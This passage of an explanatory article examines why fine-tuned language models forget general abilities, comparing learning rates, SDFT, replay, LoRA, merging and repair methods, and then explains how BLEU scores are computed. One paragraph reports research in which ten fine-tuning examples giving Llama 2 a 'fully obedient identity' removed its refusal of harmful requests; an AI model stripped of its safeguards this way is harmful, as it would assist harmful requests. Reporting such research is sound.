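| SFT, rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$, batches of 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
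| SFT, rate $10^{-5}$, batches of 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.0 | −1.2 |

The gentler run was better on both counts here, but not in every case. When the new task was following instructions, the gentler SFT run gained 18.2 points, while the harsher one gained 22.6. A smaller Llama model with one billion parameters, trained on MMLU, gained 6.2 points and lost 2.7 with gentle SFT, but gained 8.7 and lost almost nothing with reinforcement learning.

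Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already found the same pattern. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on medical calculations, such as working out a patient's stroke risk score from a short note. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ increased the average medical score from 53.4% to 55.8%, but lowered the average on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following from 69.2% to 38.1%. One of the three models, Gemma 3 4B, did not improve even on the medical calculations at the higher rate.

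Why should smaller steps help, if the model has to learn the same thing in the end? In the earlier estimate from gradients, the change in the old loss is proportional to the step size, so ten steps of a tenth the size do about as much harm as one large step. But that estimate leaves out a term that grows with the square of the step. Ten small steps contribute only a tenth as much of it as one large step. Lin and colleagues prove a bound with this shape. If training lowers the loss on the new data by an amount $D$, the loss on the old data rises by at most

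$$k_1 D + k_2 D^2 s,$$

in slightly different symbols from theirs, where $s$ is the effective step size and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. This is only a ceiling on the damage, and its first term does not shrink with the step. Experiments by Marek and colleagues fit it well, though. They trained tiny language models on English and then on Spanish until each reached the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates preserved more English up to a point, beyond which they only took proportionally more steps.

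The harm also depends on how surprising the training text is. SFT pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it, so a token with probability 0.01 gets about ten times the push of one with probability 0.9. Lin and colleagues found that their models gave most tokens in the medical answers a probability close to 1. The exceptions were often technical details, such as the conversion factor for an opioid dose. By their analysis, the largest safe step shrinks as the number of these hard tokens grows. Consistent with this, a model they trained to label shopping results without writing out any reasoning tolerated a higher learning rate. Answers the model writes itself contain few hard tokens, so on-policy training probably protects it in partly the same way as small steps do.

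### What is left of the case against SFT

These results refute the claim by Shenfeld and colleagues that SFT matches reinforcement learning "only by sacrificing prior knowledge". Shenfeld and colleagues may have concluded this because their learning rates were too high. The lowest rate they tried for SFT on a language model was $10^{-5}$. At half that rate, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 3B trained on the medical data scored 33.4% on the general tests, compared with 62.0% at $10^{-6}$. Learning rates do not transfer exactly between datasets and batch sizes, but SFT could well have done better at a lower rate.

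The KL account could still be right, because it ties forgetting to the divergence and not to the training method. A gentle SFT run may have diverged less. Joshi and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, but they did track the training loss and how far the weights had moved. Neither distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. The finding about weights agrees with the weak results for weight changes in the toy task. A useful next experiment would be to measure the divergence of their two SFT models on the tool-use prompts. If it were about the same for both, that would be strong evidence against the KL account.

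On-policy training may still have an advantage when the settings are less than ideal. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues introduced in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). SDFT uses the same stored answers as SFT but does not train the model to copy them. The model, as the student, writes its own answer $\hat y$ to a prompt $x$. A second copy, as the teacher, sees the prompt together with the stored answer $y^*$. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

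$$L_{\text{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\bigr).$$

The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, so no stronger model is necessary.

Joshi and colleagues chose each method's settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in general abilities. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, the two were nearly equal. On questions from the American bar exam, SDFT was clearly better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT could also be used at a wider range of learning rates before its losses became severe, but it still caused catastrophic forgetting at high enough rates. Training with SDFT took about 1.9 times as many resources as SFT.

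An independent comparison is less favourable to SDFT. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four models on tool use and tested them on five general benchmarks. On three of the four models, SDFT retained more general ability than SFT but learned less of the new task. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SDFT did not reduce general abilities, but it lowered accuracy on the new task from 52.6% to 35.1%. On Qwen3 8B Base, SDFT learned slightly more than SFT and retained less, mainly because the model's instruction-following score fell from 40.8% to 17.1%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that SDFT, like reinforcement learning, works best where the model already has some ability. If the student's own answers are mostly wrong, the teacher's corrections to them may be of little use.

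### When a smaller learning rate does more harm

A low learning rate can also leave a model only partway through learning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 14B Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and to 40.5% with a rate of $10^{-5}$. The run with the lower rate had also learned less mathematics.

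At the higher rate, over eight passes through the data, the instruction-following score fell to about 36% by step 20, recovered to 58% by step 80, and ended at 68%, above where it started. The average answer on the same test grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 by step 20, then shrank to 3,800 by the end. The score fell early in training because the model had learned to reason at length but not yet to bring its reasoning to a conclusion.

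The run at the low learning rate probably did badly because it stopped too early. One pass takes 80 steps. At a fifth of the full learning rate, those steps move the model roughly as far as 16 steps at the full rate, which is close to where the score was lowest during the dip. Two passes at the low rate correspond to about 32 steps at the full rate, and the score was still only 41.6%.

This limits the advice of Joshi and colleagues more than it contradicts it. Their models were already instruction-tuned, and two passes at a low learning rate were enough to learn the new tasks. Ren and colleagues started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to behave as assistants, and trained them on answers of up to 16,384 tokens. A developer who lowers the learning rate has to check that the model has finished learning. More training does not always reverse the loss, either. IBM's Granite 4.1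 8B Base scored 55.2% before training and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end. Very aggressive training, with sixteen passes at a constant rate of $10^{-4}$, damaged even performance in mathematics.

The recovery is harder for the KL account to explain than anything in the work of Joshi and colleagues. A model trained for 640 steps does better on the general tests than one trained for 20, even though it has probably moved further from its starting point. The larger movement is a conjecture, because Ren and colleagues did not measure the divergence. If it is right, forgetting does not simply increase with KL divergence when the training also teaches skills that carry over to other tasks.

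Data quality also mattered. After training with the same settings on lower-quality solutions from the NuminaMath collection, the same model scored 52.8% on instruction following, and its score on a programming benchmark fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on the final explanations from the carefully checked solutions, without the long reasoning, raised both scores.

### Room in the network

A network can store only a limited amount, so one that is already full has to overwrite something to learn. Marek and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of six million weights on mixtures of English and Spanish, one with 20 tokens per weight and another with 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve only by getting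 worse at English.

Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so the limit may matter in practice. But it cannot explain most of the losses described so far. The Llama model that lost 33 points under one SFT setting lost nothing and learned more under another, so it must have had enough capacity. Joshi and colleagues also found much the same pattern in a Qwen model twice the size, which forgot severely with harsh settings and little with gentle ones.

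### Replaying old text

The oldest remedy is to mix earlier material into the new training. In its general form, replay adds a second term to the loss,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old material counts. The replay term can be the ordinary next-token loss on old text. It can also be the KL divergence between the starting model and the tuned model on that text, which is zero as long as the predictions stay the same.

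Most developers who adapt someone else's model do not have the text it was trained on. Marek and colleagues have the model generate a substitute. They give it only the marker that opens a document, and it produces text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract or a Python script. In a series of four toy tasks, replaying these self-generated examples eliminated forgetting.

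They then trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the KL penalty, the model learned Verilog and lost almost nothing on three multiple-choice tests. The penalty worked about as well whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from the public training data of a different model, OLMo 3. Replaying the OLMo text with the next-token loss instead caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because this loss trains the model to imitate a second unfamiliar source. The KL penalty only keeps the model's predictions close to what they already were. Replay also allowed high learning rates without much forgetting, which reduces the number of training steps, although each step must process the extra text.

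This may explain why Thede and colleagues found replay unreliable when they fine-tuned models on legal data. Adding general examples reduced some losses and increased others, particularly in default behaviour and in following instructions and formats. The examples came from outside sources rather than the models themselves, and in SFT they entered through the ordinary loss, which resembles the version of replay that failed on Verilog. However, multiple-choice tests can miss changes in behaviour, so the KL penalty's success on Verilog does not show that it would have prevented the losses Thede and colleagues measured.

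### LoRA and merging

LoRA limits what training can change, and for some years it had a reputation as a safe choice. That reputation owes much to a 2024 paper by Biderman, Portes and colleagues, whose finding is its title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Thede and colleagues confirmed both parts of that finding on legal data. When they raised either the rank of the added matrices or the learning rate, the models did better on legal tests but forgot more. LoRA therefore reduced forgetting only by also limiting how much the models improved.

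Merging takes place after training. In its simplest form, it averages the weights of the two models,

$$W = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{tuned}},$$

so that $\alpha = 0$ restores the starting model and $\alpha = 1$ keeps the tuned one. Thede and colleagues tried this and several more elaborate versions, some of which discard most of the weight changes before combining the models. All of them traded legal performance for retention. Preference training with DPO on top of a merged model recovered part of the legal performance but did not remove the trade-off. One weakness of these tests is that there was not always much to give up. Ordinary SFT had improved the legal score of the mid-sized Llama by 9.6%, but those of the Qwen and Gemma models by less than 2%.

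Lin and colleagues compared such remedies on the medical calculations, where the gains were larger. The table gives average scores for their three models, in percent.

| Method | Medical, rate $10^{-6}$ | General, rate $10^{-6}$ | Medical, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | General, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
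| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Merging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Less weight on hard tokens (TALR) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

The penalty on weight changes hardly helped at the higher rate, as one would expect if the distance the weights move is a poor predictor of forgetting. Lin and colleagues' method, TALR, multiplies the loss on each token by a factor that is small when the model assigns the token a low probability. At the higher rate, it recovered 12 points of general ability and lost less than 2 points of medical skill.

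LoRA probably looks worse here than it is. It usually needs a higher learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning, and these rates may have been too low for it to learn the task. Its general average is also pulled down by a Gemma model that collapsed to 12.4% at both rates. The two Qwen models retained far more with LoRA than with plain SFT at the higher rate. Marek and colleagues, who also used one low rate for every method, found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. Training only a small number of weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general abilities.

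Merging restored much of the general ability lost at the higher learning rate, raising the general score from 38.1% to 64.4%, but it lowered the medical score by almost 16 points. The model trained with plain SFT at the lower rate scored higher than the merged model on both measures.

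## Is the ability gone, or only no longer shown?

A test score can fall for different reasons. Suppose a fine-tuned model fails a word problem it used to solve. The ability may be lost, meaning that training destroyed it and no prompt would produce the right answer from these weights. It may be uncalled, meaning that it is still in the weights but the prompt no longer triggers it, because the model now treats the problem as some other kind of request. Or it may be mis-scored, meaning that the model solves the problem but writes the answer in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate these cases, since a question that goes from right to wrong may reflect knowledge that the test no longer elicits.

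### Right answers that the program misses

The simplest way to find mis-scored answers is to read the output, which is how Harmon and colleagues found the answers inside Python programs. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

A test score can fall much further than the ability it is meant to measure. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, but its score on the much harder MATH-500 fell only from 53.2% to 26.4%. A model that had forgotten arithmetic could not solve a quarter of the harder problems, so most of the GSM8K collapse must have another cause. The tests also differ in format. GSM8K prompts include eight worked examples and answers are graded by looking for an exact number, while MATH-500 prompts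 include no examples and the answer is expected in a box. We can't tell from the scores alone what the model wrote instead of a number.

The same model's score on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, rose from 50.6% to 87.8% after fine-tuning on medical questions. Those questions teach very little about everyday situations, but they do give a model practice at multiple-choice questions, so the starting model probably had much of the ability HellaSwag tests and was bad at showing it.

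### Mistaking one task for another

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an explanation for uncalled abilities in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). A language model has to infer from the prompt which task it faces. On their account, fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task and leaves the old abilities in place. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, report that the evidence for this hypothesis included synthetic data and small networks. They express a similar idea as a formula, here in plainer symbols:

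$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{answer} \mid c)\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $c$ runs over the model's abilities. Take an invented model with two of them, arithmetic and summarising contracts. Its arithmetic gives the right answer to a sum 95% of the time, and its summarising does so 5% of the time. If the model treats 98% of sums as arithmetic, it scores about 93%. If fine-tuning on contracts lowers that share to 20%, the score falls to

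$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.23,$$

although the model is as good at arithmetic as before.

If this is what happens, a different prompt should bring the old behaviour back without changing the weights. Sun and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights that had learned several tasks one after another. In one of their examples, a model seems to have confused two tasks. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, it replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a topic-sorting task in its later training.

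In the first test, the models received the opening part of a correct line of reasoning and finished it themselves. Llama 2 13B returned to its earlier accuracy on one of these sentence-comparison tasks when given 30% of the reasoning, and on another when given 40%. But the researchers' own check found that anything beyond the first 20% can give away information about the answer. With 20%, the 7B and 13B models recovered only part of their lost accuracy.

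The second experiment added a string of meaningless tokens to the end of the prompt. For each task, it used 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. A search program then swapped tokens in the string, one at a time, to make a chosen target text more probable. With the resulting strings, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered all of them on one task.

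This shows that the tuned weights can still produce the right answers. It is weaker evidence that the model still has the ability, because the program searched separately for each question, targeting either the correct answer or the first fifth of some correct reasoning. These tasks have only two or three possible answers, and such a search might push a model towards any of them. The evidence would be stronger if the same search usually failed when it targeted a wrong answer, or on questions the model had never been able to answer. The runs that targeted only the start of the reasoning are more convincing, because the model had to write the rest itself.

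### Facts that survive in the weights

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues designed a test in which the recovery step could not supply the missing knowledge. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a network from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

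Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the network had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from many points in training, briefly trained each copy on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Training on one person's birthday does not reveal another's, so a network that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of training scored 96%.

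The accuracy plotted during training is based only on the first token of each answer, while the recovery test requires the whole answer to match. The stricter test gave the higher score, so the difference in scoring cannot explain the recovery. By the end of training, the model had lost only about 4% of the facts, although an ordinary before-and-after test would have shown a loss of 80 points or more.

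The damage occurs early because the two sets of questions pull the weights in opposite directions at the start, as with the conflicting gradients described earlier. The first 150 steps change the weights mostly along the directions in which they moved when the network first learned to answer questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these steps undo that learning but leave the network's knowledge of the facts intact. Later steps change the weights in quite different directions, particularly in the lowest layers, the ones nearest the input.

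They therefore tried freezing the lowest layers during the last stage and compared this with other remedies. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on the new people.

| Training on the new people | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change afterwards | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing the seven lowest layers and stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
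| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Even the best of these scores is well below the 96% that brief retraining reached. Freezing layers also hurts performance on some tasks. Freezing three layers raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score on the eight TRACE tasks from 47.4% to 53.2%, but when the task was to learn corrections to individual facts, freezing the same three layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%.

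Real models can recover just as quickly. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it on ten other harmful requests paired with refusals, and the share returned to about 99%. These recovery examples did contain the missing behaviour, and ten of them might teach refusal even to a model that had forgotten its safety training entirely. The result strongly suggests that restoring refusal takes few examples, but it is poor evidence that the old training had survived.

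### Repairs that draw on the starting model

Several methods published in 2026 restore general abilities to fine-tuned models. All of them use the starting model in some way, which limits what they reveal about the tuned weights.

Abro and Tahir work on the difference between the two sets of weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns $u_i v_i^\top$, each with a strength $s_i$. They split up the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix in this way, discard the weak patterns and add the strong ones back to the original weights:

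$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{start}} + \sum_{s_i > \tau} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

For a square matrix, the threshold $\tau$ is about 2.9 times the median strength. In one matrix of a Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 patterns exceeded it. The idea is that the strong patterns carry the new skill, while the weak ones are noise that builds up during training and damages other abilities.

They applied the repair to 14 fine-tuned models, each with nine general tests. Thirty of the 126 scores had fallen by at least three points, and the repair recovered 80.9% of the loss on average. The models kept 97.3% of their performance on the tasks they were fine-tuned for. In the medical model, the GSM8K score rose from 1.1% to 81.6%, and the medical score stayed at about 75%.

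The formula includes the original weights, so the restored mathematical ability may have come entirely from them. The result does show that the model could have the medical skill without the damage. That may not hold for every task, since Lin and colleagues' models lost much of their medical skill when merged. The noise explanation has less support. Averaging the two sets of weights equally, without separating strong patterns from weak ones, recovered 76.3% of the loss and did better on GSM8K, at 85.9%. The more elaborate method mainly preserved more of the general scores that fine-tuning had happened to improve.

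Tang and colleagues, who measured the average loss of 33.2 points, use the starting and tuned models together without changing the weights of either. In their method, SFT-as-context, the tuned model answers first. The starting model then receives the question and this answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. On average, this closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. On the competition mathematics test, for example, the combination scored 53.8%, only 2.2 points below the tuned models. On nutrition questions, it replied in the user's language 73.7% of the time, which the tuned models had almost stopped doing.

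The starting model writes the final text, so the recovery doesn't show what the tuned weights still hold. In a more informative control experiment, the tuned nutrition models received their own first answer as context. They replied in the right language only 1.3% of the time, even though the prompt explicitly asked for it. Asking was therefore not enough to bring out the ability. This does not prove that the ability was lost, because Zheng and colleagues' network also failed the ordinary questions while it still held nearly all the facts.

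A different group, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, attach a small second network to the tuned model. It reads the model's internal activations and adds a correction just before the output:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h_{\text{tuned}} + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{correction}}.$$

The factor $\lambda(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the tuned task, where the fine-tuned behaviour should remain. Another network generates the correction network's weights from the differences between the tuned and starting models' activations on 150 general prompts.

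They tested the repair on six LoRA-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, whose tuning tasks had not been used to train it. Before the repair, the models' average score on 15 general tests was about 82% of the starting models' average. The repair raised this to 93.4%, closing roughly three fifths of the gap, and the models kept 99.5% of their scores on the tuned tasks.

Some of this improvement is probably new learning. The correction networks trained on labelled examples for the same 15 benchmarks, and some repaired models scored higher than the model they started from. One repaired Qwen model scored 70.4% on a science test, compared with 51.4% for the starting model. Other losses remained after the repair. A Llama model tuned to classify contract clauses fell from 64.0% to 28.1% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives about 25%, and the repair raised its score only to 28.4%.

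With LoRA, a developer who has kept the added weights separate can also switch them off and get the starting model back, with its original abilities intact, but it will again fail at the new task.

### What the difference means in practice

A user who asks for a sum and gets a wrong answer is worse off whether the model has lost the ability or the prompt has failed to elicit it. Users don't follow their questions with a string of meaningless tokens, found by search, to recover the ability. But the developer needs to know the cause to choose the right repair.

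The law firm's Run B lost 18 points in school mathematics. If the answers marked wrong contain correct results in an unexpected form, the firm can correct the scoring program or ask for the format more clearly. The model needs no retraining unless other software depends on that format. Overlap scores can also mis-score an answer because of its style or length. If the model summarises the word problems instead of solving them, a few worked examples in the prompt may be enough. Otherwise, a short round of training on old kinds of question may restore far more than those questions could teach, as it did with the invented people.

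If neither works, the firm should assume the ability is lost, although failing to recover it does not prove this. The firm can then average the tuned weights with the original ones, repeat the fine-tuning with gentler settings, or send mathematics questions to the original model. All three options require a copy of the original model, so the firm should keep one.

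## How is a BLEU score computed?

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU in *BLEU*, a 2002 IBM paper, to test translation programs without waiting for people to read the output. Human evaluations could take weeks or months, while developers changed their programs daily. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy" because the score was meant as an automatic stand-in for human evaluation. BLEU treats a translation as better the closer it is to a professional one, and measures closeness by counting the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, that the two texts share. A token here is usually a whole word or a punctuation mark, not one of the word pieces that language models work with.

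The same calculation works for any answer that has a reference answer. Suppose a model has to sum up the result of a drug trial, and the stored reference is "the drug lowers blood pressure in most adult patients", which has nine tokens. Here are three answers it might give:

| Answer | Text | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | the drug raises blood pressure in most adult patients | No |
| Reworded | most adults see their blood pressure fall on this drug | Yes |
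| Short | the drug lowers blood pressure | Yes, but incomplete |

### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU is based on precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Eight of the nine words in the reversed answer occur in the reference, so its precision for single words is 8/9. Two of its eight pairs of neighbouring words, "drug raises" and "raises blood", are missing from the reference, so its precision for pairs is 6/8. Its precision is 4/7 for runs of three words and 3/6 for runs of four.

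Plain precision rewards repetition. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, a program translates a sentence as "the the the the the the the", and one of the references is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the precision for single words is 7/7. To prevent this, BLEU clips the counts: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice there, so the precision falls to 2/7. In general,

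$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in the answer},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference})}{\text{number of n-grams in the answer}},$$

where $g$ runs over the different n-grams of length $n$ in the answer.

BLEU combines the precisions for $n = 1$ to $4$ by taking their geometric mean, $(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$. Papineni and colleagues found that precision falls roughly exponentially as the word sequences get longer, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the precision for single words. They regarded matching single words as a sign that a translation has the right content, and matching longer sequences as a sign that it reads well. Stopping at four words gave the best agreement with their English-speaking judges, although stopping at three or five did about as well.

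For the reversed answer, the geometric mean is

$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\times\tfrac{6}{8}\times\tfrac{4}{7}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.66.$$

An answer with "reduces" in place of "raises" would also score 0.66, because neither word is in the reference and the formula doesn't account for meaning. The score also depends on the position of the changed word. Replacing the third word, "lowers", breaks two matching word pairs, three runs of three words and three runs of four. Replacing the last word, "patients", breaks only one sequence of each length, and the score would be 0.86.

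### The penalty for short answers

Precision measures only how much of the answer appears in a reference, so a very short answer can get perfect precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs only "of the" for a sentence of about sixteen words. Both words occur in one of the references, as does the pair, so precision is perfect for single words and for pairs. The short answer about the drug also gets perfect precision, because all its sequences of up to four words occur in the reference, even though it leaves out which patients the drug helps.

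The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, the share of the reference that the answer covers. Papineni and colleagues rejected this because they wanted to use several references for each sentence, and a good translation uses only one of the possible wordings. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", then "I always invariably perpetually do" covers more of their words than "I always do" but is a worse translation. ROUGE, a related family of scores used mostly for summaries, does emphasise recall. It divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the reference, so the short answer gets 5/9 for single words. A common variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

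BLEU instead multiplies the geometric mean by a brevity penalty. If the answer has $c$ tokens and the reference has $r$, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r,\\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r,\end{cases}$$

and the complete score is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\times(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}.$$

An answer 90% as long as the reference keeps about 89% of its score, an answer half as long keeps 37%, and an answer a quarter as long keeps 5%. The short answer has five tokens and the reference has nine, so the penalty is $e^{1-9/5} = e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$.

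| Answer | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Reworded | 4/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 1 | 0 |
| Short | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The only wrong answer gets the highest score. The reworded answer shares four words with the reference ("most", "blood", "pressure" and "drug"), because BLEU treats "adults" and "adult" as different tokens, and it scores zero.

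BLEU has no separate penalty for long answers because extra words already lower the precision. An answer that repeated the whole reference and then added nine words of explanation, none of them matching, would score 0.45, the same as the short answer. A fine-tuned model can therefore lose points by becoming either wordier or terser.

### Several references

When there are several references, an n-gram matches if it occurs in any of them, and clipping limits its matches to its highest count in any single reference. The brevity penalty uses the reference whose length is closest to the answer's. If an answer takes its opening from one reference and its ending from another, all its single words can still match, but longer n-grams that span the join may not.

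A second reference can greatly change a score. Suppose the stored answers for the drug trial also include "most adults see their blood pressure drop with this drug". The precisions of the reworded answer rise to 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 and 3/7, and its score rises from 0 to 0.58. The reversed answer's score stays at 0.66, which is still higher.

BLEU scores generally rise with the number of references, so scores computed with different numbers of references are not comparable. In tests by Papineni and colleagues, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. When they instead used a single reference for each news story, picked at random from four translations, the ranking of the systems stayed the same. They concluded that one reference can be enough if the test set is large and the references do not all come from the same translator. Reference answers written by a single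 language model for a whole test set would not meet the second condition.

### Comparison with human ratings

The evidence that persuaded people to use BLEU came from five sets of English translations of Chinese news. Three commercial translation programs produced one set each, and the other two came from a native English speaker and a person who was a native speaker of neither language. On about 500 sentences with two references each, the programs scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, the non-native translator scored 0.19, and the native English speaker scored 0.26.

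Papineni and colleagues then had 20 people rate the translations of 50 of these sentences from 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers who judged only how readable and fluent the English was. The other ten were native Chinese speakers living in the United States, who could compare the translations with the original. Across the five sets of translations, BLEU's correlation with the average rating was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

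These correlations are less impressive than they look. Each rests on five points, and the two human translators scored far above the three programs, so any measure that separated people from the translation software of 2002 would have correlated well. BLEU's agreement with the judges on the order of the two closest programs is better evidence. BLEU also correlated more closely with the judges who could not check the meaning. The Chinese speakers found no reliable difference between the two human translators, but one translator's BLEU score was a third higher than the other's. This suggests that BLEU was better at detecting fluent English than faithful translation, as one would expect from a score that is higher for the reversed answer than for the reworded one.

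### Whole test sets and single answers

Papineni and colleagues did not expect BLEU to score individual sentences accurately. They acknowledged that a program that wrote "East Asian economy" would lose many points if all the references happened to say "economy of East Asia". They argued that such differences in wording cancel out over a large test set, because they affect all programs alike and the references come from translators with different styles. That argument is weaker when BLEU is used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has changed how the model phrases nearly every answer, the differences mostly shift the score in the same direction, and a larger test set does not remove their effect.

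Corpus BLEU, the original version, pools the counts from the whole test set instead of averaging the scores of single answers. For each n-gram length, it divides the total number of clipped matches by the total number of n-grams in the answers. It then takes the geometric mean of these precisions. The brevity penalty also uses total lengths, so a long answer can make up for a short one. If the three answers about the drug were the whole test set, the precisions would be 17/24, 11/21, 7/18 and 5/15. The answers have 24 tokens in total and the references 27, so the penalty would be $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.88$ and corpus BLEU would be 0.41. The average of the three separate scores is 0.37.

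The zeros of the reworded answer do less harm in corpus BLEU, because the other answers supply some matching sequences of three and four words. There is also a difference in weighting. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, write a simplified version of the pooled precision as

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{w}\cdot\frac{m_i}{w_i},$$

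where answer $i$ has $m_i$ matches among its $w_i$ n-grams and $w$ is the total number of n-grams. Each answer counts in proportion to its length, whereas a plain average gives every answer the same weight. In a retention suite that mixes essays with one-line replies, the essays would largely decide corpus BLEU.

Cavalin and colleagues inspected 345 papers and found only one that averaged the BLEU scores of individual sentences. They argue that more researchers should do this, because in their data the average agreed much better with human judgments than corpus BLEU did. But their calculation probably contains an error. Corpus BLEU averaged 0.29 across 492 sets of translations, but 0.43 when they recomputed it on random resamples of the same test sets. Resampling should hardly change the average. An earlier paper, *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen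 and Cherry, 2014), found a much smaller advantage. For translations into English, averaging sentence scores weighted by reference length raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.72 to about 0.76, but did not change the agreement on how to rank the systems.

Anyone who scores answers one at a time has to deal with the zeros. A single answer often has no run of four words in common with its reference, however good it is, and one zero makes the whole product zero. Without a correction, the reworded answer scores no better than an answer about the weather. Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. SacreBLEU's *bleu.py*, part of a widely used program for computing BLEU, offers three ways of doing this. The default, exponential smoothing, counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. The reworded answer has eight runs of three words and seven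 runs of four, so $p_3$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}/8 = 1/16$ and $p_4$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{4}/7 = 1/28$. The score is then

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{9}\times\tfrac{1}{16}\times\tfrac{1}{28}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.10.$$

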